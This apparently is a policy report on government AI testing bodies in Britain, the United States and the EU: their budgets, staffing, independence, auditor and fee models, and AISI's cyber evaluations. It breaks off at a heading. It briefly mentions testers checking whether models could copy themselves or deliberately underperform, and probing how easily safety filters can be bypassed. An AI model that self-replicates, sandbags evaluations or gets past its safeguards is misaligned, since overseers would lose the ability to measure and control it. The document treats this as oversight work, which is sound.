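On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an "additional £120 million investment" but didn't give a period. (The £240 million and the £120 million add up to £360 million, but The New York Times printed its figure five months before the announcement, so this is presumably a coincidence.) If the Treasury spreads the new money over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year, two-thirds more than the settlement alone provides. If it spreads the money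 over five years, the increase is £24 million a year. Either increase would pay for more hiring, so the flat headcount of 2026 may be temporary.

The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab is separate from the institute, so its funding shouldn't count towards the institute's.

The AI Security Institute seems to have moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The government's page for the institute lists it under the Cabinet Office, and the minister's October statement also came from there. The institute's website still names the technology department, but it is probably out of date.

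### The American center

After CAISI's founding in 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In April 2024 the American and British governments signed an agreement to make their institutes' testing compatible, and the institutes ran several joint tests over the following months. The two looked very similar at that point, but the British institute has since gained far more funding and staff than the American one.

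Reports give CAISI's annual budget as either $10 million or $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to government computer systems. The appropriation plus half the loan comes to $15 million, the figure IFP and Transformer use. ABC News leaves out the loan and gives $10 million.

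The larger figure is a better guide to what CAISI could spend in 2026, but probably not in 2027. The American fiscal year ends on 30 September, so the two-year loan had ended by the time ABC News published its story in November. Unless other money has replaced the loan, CAISI has a third less to spend than it had in the summer, while its work is growing.

The conflicting comparisons with Britain come from the same choice. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the £60 million settlement is worth about $80 million a year, eight times $10 million, which fits ABC News' statement that CAISI gets about an eighth of its counterpart's budget. The website's £66 million is worth about $89 million, 5.9 times $15 million, which fits Transformer's "almost six times". Neither outlet published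 its arithmetic, but the two ratios seem to describe the same pair of budgets. The October money will widen the gap again.

The difference is larger still as a share of total government spending. IFP calculated that the United States would have to give its center $850 million a year to match Britain's share. This comparison is a useful measure of political priority, but it is a poor guide to how much funding a center needs, because testing a given model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

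CAISI's staff size is harder to establish. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many people, so if Britain has about 115, CAISI has fewer than 40. The budget suggests a roughly similar number. IFP puts the full yearly cost of a technical employee, including overheads, at about $350,000. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most 42 people and $10 million for at most 28, with nothing left for computing power or contractors. A staff of 25 to 40 fits both estimates, and departures this year may have brought it closer to 25.

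The president has requested more money for CAISI, $27 million in fiscal year 2027. Of that, $11 million is base funding and $16 million is for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress at home and abroad. IFP notes that officials wrote the request before the release of Mythos in April. The total is close to the $26 million IFP thinks a minimal center would need, but under a third of the $84 million it thinks would cover all of CAISI's assigned tasks. Congress would still have to approve the money, and the dispute over the House's $20 million ceiling showed that even members who want a bigger center can't easily get one.

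### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is a regulator that also tests AI models, so its total staff isn't comparable with the British or American figures. When the European Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The office's closest equivalent to the British testers is the unit that evaluates frontier models, which had 36 staff when the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

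That is about a quarter of the planned total and close to the likely size of CAISI. A single count isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. The office is the only one of the three bodies with the power to compel companies, but it has perhaps a third as many specialists as the British body, which has no powers. Its costs are part of the Commission's wider budget, so there is no simple yearly figure to compare with Britain's £60 million.

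### Other countries

Counts of similar bodies elsewhere vary with the definition. The New York Times lists seven countries: Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents in an international network that first met in November 2024, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) refers to ten "other countries". The network's ten founding members included Britain itself, the United States and the EU, so fewer than ten were national institutes outside Britain.

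Most of these bodies are small, and several were added to older institutions. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. Singapore gave the role to an existing research center at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea launched its institute in November 2024 within a state electronics laboratory and planned for about 30 people. That month, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own institute, or C$10 million a year, which is less than CAISI's appropriation. Australia promised about A$30 million in late 2025 and opened its center in 2026. These are launch figures, and some governments may have raised them since.

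India and China chose looser arrangements. The Indian institute is a hub for universities and other partners, which do most of the research. China's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research institutes, some of which test models independently. It has no single staff or budget to compare with Britain's.

Even institutes with small budgets do some testing. In 2025 teams from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia joined Britain in an exercise on testing AI agents. Other countries can test cheaply partly because the British institute gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, which several national institutes now use. Far fewer institutes get early access to unreleased models. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside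 the United States to get it for safety testing. A country whose testers get a model only when customers do can warn the public about it but can do little to prevent the first misuse.

### How the growth compares with the technology's

The doubling time of a quantity that grows from N₁ to N₂ over a period t is

t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁).

Britain's institute had 23 technical researchers on 5 February 2024 and "more than 100" on 12 October 2026. If the later figure was exactly 100, the team grew 4.3-fold in 32 months, doubling about every 15 months. If it was 150, the doubling time falls only to about 12 months.

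Frontier capability has grown faster than that. The length of software task that models can complete grew about 24-fold over the same 32 months, assuming the seven-month doubling time that IFP uses. That doubling time may now be too long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and popularized the measure, found in 2025 that the doubling time since 2024 had been closer to four months, which would mean a more than 250-fold increase over 32 months.

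Testers don't need twice the staff each time models can handle tasks twice as long, so we can't conclude that the institute is six times further behind than it was. Testers can automate much of the work. IFP also expects a good set of tests to last for years, which would free its builders for other jobs, though that seems optimistic given how quickly models have outgrown other tests. But longer tasks do take longer to write and run, and somebody has to read the results. The British figures suggest that even a well-funded institute can't count on hiring to keep pace, and that its staff will have to get much more done per person.

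The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long CAISI would need to reach $84 million a year, starting from the 2026 appropriation alone, the appropriation plus the loan, or the president's full request. The faster growth rate is the British one, about 73 percent a year, or a doubling roughly every 15 months. The slower is 10 percent a year, the amount by which the $11 million base in the president's request exceeds the 2026 appropriation.

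| Starting budget | Years to $84 million at the British pace | Years at 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.9 | 22 |
| $15 million | 3.1 | 18 |
| $27 million | 2.1 | 12 |

Starting from $10 million or $15 million, CAISI would reach $84 million in 2030 at the British pace and in the second half of the 2040s at the slower one. The AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040, well before the later date. Even in 3.9 years, task lengths would grow about a hundredfold if they kept doubling every seven months, and the job that IFP priced at $84 million in 2026 would presumably cost more by then.

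However, budgets usually grow in jumps, when a legislature decides to raise them, as Britain's did in April 2023 and again in October 2026. The $84 million is about the price of one F-35A fighter jet, according to IFP, and Congress could approve it in a single year. The delay after that would come from hiring. Britain needed about eight months to go from one researcher to 23, and most likely close to two years more to pass 100, even though money was available throughout. If Congress approved the money at once, a hold of two or three years might be long enough for the United States to build a center the size of Britain's, but no feasible hold would be long enough if the budget grew by only a tenth each year.

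### Why headcount is a weak measure

The British institute lost part of its capacity in September 2026 because it lost access to new AI models, although its specialists and budget stayed the same. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, during which the institute was much less able to warn anybody about a model before its release. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks negotiating with the companies and the American government to keep that access, and that the institute's scientists were now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

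The institute's legal authority hasn't grown with its staff. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later, the institute has at least three times the technical staff it had in spring 2024, but it still has no legal right to access models.

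The number of models tested doesn't track headcount closely. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. By December 2025, about 13 months later, Beaumont put the total at more than 30, so the yearly number had hardly changed although the team was much bigger. This is probably because each evaluation had become more thorough. In 2025 testers were examining whether models could copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, and they had far more elaborate exercises for agents. That may well be a better use of people than testing twice as many models, but inefficiency could produce the same staff and model counts.

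Salaries are also a fairly small part of the cost. The institute pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000 a year. If 100 technical staff earned the maximum, their pay would come to £14.5 million, or 22 percent of a £66 million budget, before pensions and payroll taxes. The rest has to cover other staff, computing power for tests, outside contractors and research grants. A government that matched the British headcount without the rest of the budget would have little computing power for its experts' experiments.

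The quality of each employee matters more in a small team than in a large one. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's work on aligning language models. In 2023 he sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce. Losing him would reduce CAISI's abilities by much more than the roughly 3 percent of its headcount he represents. Transformer reports that the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But strong staff may have little effect if nobody has to listen to them, as seems to have happened when the government forced two Anthropic models offline in June.

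Finally, a count of one institute's staff leaves out the rest of the government. In Britain, the Government Cyber Unit has used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 public bodies, and the institute's figures include none of that work. In the United States, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of models' hacking ability, so CAISI's 25 to 40 people are only part of the country's capacity. Comparing the two institutes probably gives a fair idea of how much open, general-purpose testing each government does. But it understates American capacity in cybersecurity, perhaps by a lot, and the size of the error isn't public.

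## How does a government build an expert agency and keep it independent?

Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. A government that wants its own experts has to hire some of these people at civil service pay, and then protect their findings from pressure by companies and politicians. Britain has hired fairly well. The American center has good staff too, but in 2026 it lost two directors and its freedom to publish.

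### Pay, secondments and short stays

The British institute caps pay for most staff at £145,000, or about $195,000. The top of the ordinary American civil service scale is almost the same, with grade GS-15 at step 10 paying $195,200 in Washington in 2025. AI companies pay far more, and The New York Times reports that many of the British institute's workers gave up packages worth millions of dollars. Someone who leaves a package worth $2 million a year for two years at the British maximum forgoes about $3.6 million.

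Governments can't match that, but they can offer work that a company can't, such as testing unreleased models from several rivals. This probably appeals most to people early in their careers, like Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the British red team, and to people who have already made their money.

American agencies can bypass the ordinary pay scale by using special hiring authorities, which are exceptions to the normal civil service rules. IFP thinks CAISI's senior researchers and team leads need pay above the GS-15 ceiling. NIST, its parent, can already create senior scientific posts, but their pay topped out at about $226,000 in 2025, only 16 percent above that ceiling. NIST can also hire through the "excepted service", which skips the usual competition for federal jobs. "Direct hire" authority lets an agency appoint a qualified person without ranking all the applicants. *A National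 Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo on enlarging CAISI, recommends both, along with retention bonuses. The main benefit is faster hiring, since a candidate with a company offer won't wait months for a federal one.

Congress could go further on pay. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI set salaries for "critical technical experts" above the ordinary scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A narrower bill, which the House Science Committee approved in June 2026, limits how many such experts the center may hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number.

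Agencies can also borrow people. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows universities, nonprofits and state governments to lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years at a time, and the lender can keep paying their salaries. The law doesn't cover for-profit companies, so AI companies can't lend researchers this way. Federal agencies can also lend staff to one another. IFP regards both kinds of loan as stopgaps that wouldn't be enough even for a minimal center. Britain has drawn on its intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's interim director in 2025, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

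Some of the British staff call their time in government a "tour of duty". People who plan to stay for two years can tolerate a low salary more easily than people who plan to stay for twenty, and they bring fresh knowledge of how companies build models. But if the average stay is two years, a team of 100 has to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. Staff who expect to return to a company may also hesitate to offend it.

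Senior people are especially hard to replace. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung held two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both for personal reasons but stayed on as the institute's vice-chair. When the Cabinet Office announced the change, it had no new adviser to name.

Shares in AI companies create a sharper conflict of interest than future job prospects do. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the government, a decision he called "expensive" but right. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by mid-2026, according to The New York Times. A $100,000 holding would have grown to about $22 million over that period, before allowing for new shares issued.

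In the United States, federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances. An official with shares in an AI company can sell them, obtain a waiver or avoid work that affects the company. Avoiding such work is hardly practical at a center with a few dozen people and a handful of companies to test. Officials who sell can defer the capital gains tax, but they give up any later rise in the shares. These rules will put off some of the best-qualified recruits, but they are probably worth it, because a company could dismiss any damaging test result if the tester owned shares in a competitor.

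### What the $84 million would buy

IFP estimated what CAISI needs by first listing the tasks that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given the center. It sorted them into four workstreams, asked people at leading evaluation organizations what the work would require, and compared their answers with staffing at similar institutions. It budgeted the GS-15 maximum salary of $195,200 for each employee and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other running costs, for a total of about $351,000 per employee per year. Dividing a workstream's annual cost by that figure gives the number of employees it would fund.

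| Workstream | Yearly cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

The 10 people in the smallest workstream would follow frontier research and bring outside ideas into government, for instance through hackathons. The 70 who develop evaluations would build tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons and hidden backdoors in foreign models. They would also write standards, including for secure government data centers. IFP expects much of the test-building to happen early, and some of these people could then move to running the tests. The monitoring staff would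 test American and foreign models regularly and work with the intelligence agencies. The rest would represent the United States in standards bodies and help companies protect their technology from theft.

IFP gets from $52 million to $84 million by adding one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, then 10 percent for other overheads. It then adds 10 percent of the result for outside contractors and 8 percent for computing power. These ratios give a total of $74 million to $79 million, so the published figure presumably includes a few more managers and support staff than the ratios would produce. A little under $6 million a year would go to computing power.

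The $26 million version, calculated the same way but with smaller teams, would pay for about 46 technical staff if the proportions stayed the same. They could run basic evaluations for the worst dangers and write baseline standards, and they would meet outside groups twice a year. They would have little time to advise the intelligence agencies on what to collect about foreign AI projects.

IFP acknowledges that its flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. Paying 30 senior people $100,000 more each would add over $5 million a year at the same multiplier. IFP also assumes that other departments will help with chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and that companies will do most testing of general abilities.

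A much larger omission is the cost of secure facilities. Some tests require the government to hold a copy of a model's parameters, which foreign spies would want to steal. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a data center that could withstand attack by a hostile state. It estimates that an enlarged center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. The two estimates roughly agree on staff and running costs, which is some reason to trust them, though both rely on similar comparisons with Britain.

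The Action Plan's tasks also involve no power over companies. The $84 million is a reasonable price for a good testing center, but it wouldn't cover licensing auditors, investigating incidents or defending in court an order to halt a model. Meeting a capacity condition that also required those functions would cost more.

### Company fees and the Food and Drug Administration

An agency can charge companies fees if the legislature won't fund it. The draft Great American AI Act would allow CAISI to collect fees from large developers and from the private auditors it licenses. The best-known American precedent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has charged drug companies since 1992.

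Drug companies had long complained about slow reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, they agreed to pay for each application, and in exchange the FDA promised to meet deadlines. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in the first year to about $4.3 million by 2025. Congress renews the program every five years, after the FDA negotiates new performance goals with the industry.

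The fees quickly expanded the FDA's capacity to review drugs. The agency increased its drug review staff by 77 percent in about eight years, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

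Critics say that an agency so dependent on the industry's money is open to capture, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates. The evidence on drug safety is mixed. The same audit found that 3.1 percent of drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a small difference. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times higher for drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline than for those it approved at other times. FDA officials challenged the data, and the size of the effect remains in dispute.

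Patients gained from getting good drugs earlier, even if rushed approvals did some harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The deadlines look like a bigger problem than the fees. The original law also restricted the fees to reviews before approval, so the monitoring of drugs already on sale got little of the money until Congress loosened the rule in the 2000s.

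An AI testing center could copy the fees without the deadlines. Omitting the deadlines would matter under a scheme like OpenAI's, in which a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. A deadline like that would give staff a strong incentive to finish on time, even if the evaluation was weak.

The FDA also has two protections that CAISI lacks. It can refuse to approve a drug, so companies need its cooperation more than it needs theirs. It also collects fees from many companies, whereas perhaps five would supply most of an AI center's fees. If five companies split $84 million, each would pay about $17 million, which they could easily afford. But if the payments were voluntary, one angry company could cut the budget by a fifth by refusing to pay. A compulsory fee, set by a formula in law, would prevent that.

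### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

A government short of experts can also let companies' own staff do some of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has done this for decades. Under its current system, a manufacturer chooses and pays the employees who inspect designs and approve test results on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees at the time of the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had roughly 45 people.

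The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing as the project went on. Boeing was initially responsible for 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met safety rules, and by the end for 79 of 91, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The delegated work included MCAS, flight control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the design, and key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. MCAS forced down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

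The delegates worked under pressure from their employer. The House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, described an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegates who answered, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Several delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a delay that could destroy an aircraft, but they didn't tell the FAA.

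There are serious arguments for delegation, though. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. American airlines had also operated under much the same system from early 2009 to 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve individual delegates. It also created penalties for managers who interfere with them.

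An AI regulator that relies on outside inspectors still needs staff who understand the technology well enough to notice what the inspectors have missed. CAISI has fewer people than the FAA had overseeing Boeing alone. AI companies also often change a model's safeguards or give it new tools after testing, so an inspector's approval of the earlier version may no longer mean much.

### Independent verification organizations

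The most popular current plan for outsourced AI oversight relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to assess whether AI companies control their risks adequately. The draft Great American AI Act would require every frontier model developer with revenue above $500 million to retain one. The IVO would get access to company materials, check whether the company followed its own safety framework, judge whether the framework was good enough, and report to CAISI. CAISI could revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

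*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, describes a competitive market of expert-led verifiers working to standards that the government sets. Supporters think that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than an agency can, and that competition will improve their methods. Verifiers can also pay market salaries, which avoids the main obstacle to government hiring.

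But each company would generally choose and pay its own verifier. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw, since a strict verifier may lose its clients to a lenient one. Verifiers would be somewhat more independent than Boeing's delegates, because they would work for a separate organization and could have several clients. But there are so few large AI companies that losing one client could ruin a verifier.

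A Fortune (2026) opinion piece defends IVOs by comparing them to the accountants who audit public companies. Accountants also take money from the companies they audit, and the system works tolerably well, partly because investors can sue a negligent auditor. The draft act, however, would make IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. That would help new verifiers get started, since no small firm could survive a lawsuit over a catastrophe, but it would also make losing a license nearly the only penalty for careless work.

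Good rules could reduce the conflict. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects a race to the bottom under Illinois's AI safety law, which requires audits but gives no agency explicit authority to write detailed rules for them. He prefers the federal draft because it would require CAISI to write rules on auditors' funding and conflicts of interest. But he finds it unclear what would happen after a bad audit. CAISI could punish a company for refusing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice.

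LawAI would replace IVOs with compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged a company's risks would lose its own money. This gives the assessor a better incentive, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If such a body also assigned evaluators to companies and paid the evaluators from a compulsory fee, it would remove most of the conflict of interest while keeping the private expertise.

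On 23 July 2026 three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, a successor to the relevant part of the draft. According to BillTrack50, only "very large" developers would need ongoing assessments by an IVO. PolicyRisk puts the threshold at $5 billion in revenue and adds that the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there were enough verifiers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

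The first practical evidence may come from Connecticut. A law passed there in spring 2026 sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help companies in court but would not shield them completely. California's legislature failed to pass a similar bill. Connecticut's consumer protection department will have to supervise the IVOs, and it presumably has few people who could tell a good evaluation of a frontier model from a bad one.

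### CAISI in 2026

White House control over CAISI grew in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him four days later. Press reports attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If so, the experience that qualified Burns for the job also contributed to his removal, which may discourage other company researchers from joining the agency.

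His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In the same month, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to an account Reuters relayed in October. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. On 26 June Sen. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sent a letter of protest to Kratsios and Cairncross (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). His choice of recipients suggests that people in Congress already knew who was in charge. Budd wrote that open findings help private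 researchers, and pointed out that CAISI's published tests had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. That month the White House also announced Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and didn't mention CAISI among the agencies taking part. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

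In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). About a week later, news came that three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI policy. In November two former officials said in a story on ABC News that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. The two accounts may describe the same change. Either way, CAISI's formal place in the Commerce Department is now a poor guide to who directs its work.

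### Closeness to the president

Critics fear that the White House will politicize judgments about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts serve the public best. An administration that disliked a company could also exaggerate the dangers of its models, and Burns's removal shows how strongly this administration felt about Anthropic.

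There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a test result, but CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders would have no way to notice. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. The British institute also keeps much of its research private. Halting all published assessments is harder to defend, because CAISI could leave out the dangerous details, as it presumably did when it published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May.

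The best argument for moving CAISI closer to the president is that CAISI had little influence before. According to Transformer, Fall was briefed on the abilities of Anthropic's new models before the government forced them offline in June. Yet the decision came out of a struggle among people who had influence with the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Cairncross took part in the White House's early discussions of Mythos, so testers who report to him have a better chance of being heard.

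Closeness to the president might also bring the center more money, since an adviser who sees him regularly can press for a larger budget more effectively than the head of a standards agency. Kratsios has told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to a headline on FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. But there is little evidence yet that closeness increases funding, because the $27 million request for 2027 predates the new arrangement.

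An agency can advise the president directly without taking informal orders from his staff. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a law making the center's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with authority to put urgent warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and to call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. The director would then have a legal right to deliver bad news, whereas the White House can now ask CAISI for advice when it wants and otherwise ignore it.

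Britain's institute is also close to the head of government and is no more independent in law. It is part of a ministry, and ministers could stop it from publishing at any time. While Leung was both its technology chief and the prime minister's adviser, she could take its findings directly to Downing Street. Transformer cites these links as one sign that the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work.

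The British arrangement has worked better mainly because successive governments wanted it to. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded the institute, and it kept its funding under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Its staff have continued to publish. But the institute depends on political goodwill, which CAISI also had until fairly recently. A prime minister who disliked the institute's findings could treat it much as the White House has treated CAISI.

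### Bills that would put CAISI into law

No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration could close it or reassign its work. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026, would establish the center in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would also authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Obernolte, the sponsor, called the funding "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to help "get that number right" later, according to Roll Call.

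The more ambitious draft Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and make it responsible for licensing IVOs. These sums are only authorizations, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Transformer reports that the draft's broad ban on state AI laws left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so its sponsors have tried to pass it in parts.

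Bullock argues that Congress should create the legal structure early, even if the Commerce Department uses it badly at first. Building regulatory expertise takes longer than a crisis allows, and a later administration could use powers that already existed. He concedes that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety. An agency with new duties and an indifferent secretary might spend its first years licensing weak auditors, and companies would then resist attempts to raise the standard.

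Establishing CAISI in law would protect its existence and tasks better than its independence. Under the draft act, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and an administration could still remove a new director after four days. Congress could give the director a fixed term, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of federal labor boards despite such protection while their lawsuits continued. A legal duty to publish assessments, with an exception for dangerous details, would probably protect the agency's independence better. Congress and the press could see when a report was missing, and an official who wanted to suppress one would have to break the law or rely openly on the exception.

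Some lawmakers would rather move CAISI from Commerce to another department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding that a profitable model is dangerous. The Energy Department has secure laboratories, supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, so it could reduce the setup costs that IFP left out. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence, and progressives envision a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A separate department would have more prestige and a seat in the cabinet, but the president could still fire its secretary.

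## What does a government need to test a frontier model itself?

Even an agency with secure legal status needs to be able to run tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published unusually detailed accounts of its cyber tests in 2026, so outsiders can follow most of the process. Running the tests is fairly cheap. Getting early access to the models and writing tasks they can't already do are harder.

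### What the tester receives

A pre-deployment evaluation starts with an agreement between a government and a company. CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI can test the companies' models before and after release, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Britain's AISI also relies on voluntary partnerships and announced one with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI.

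A company usually lets testers send requests to a copy of the model on its own servers and seldom hands over the parameters. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one for somebody who gets past its filters. They also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the filters are to get past.

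Government testers also benefit from information that companies are less willing to share, such as the model's full written reasoning, details of its training and the company's own test results. Outside evaluators commonly get little of this information and little time, so they may miss a dangerous ability or report one that the model doesn't have.

### How AISI builds its tasks

The institute's basic cyber exercise is the "capture the flag" task, which human hackers also use for practice. Testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed computer system, and the model has to find and exploit the flaw to retrieve the flag. A program can then check the answer. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 of these tasks in four tiers of difficulty. They cover skills such as breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and working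 out what a program does without seeing its source code.

To judge how hard a task is, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need. It has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on informed guesses for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months.

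Writing good tasks takes a lot of skilled labor. By November 2024, AISI had spent thousands of hours on its test suites, which also covered chemistry, biology and safeguards. The tasks go out of date quickly. No model could complete the expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts. The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI therefore can't use this suite to find the longest task the model could complete. An agency that wants to measure next year's models has to start writing harder tasks before it knows what those models will be like.

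### The 32-step attack

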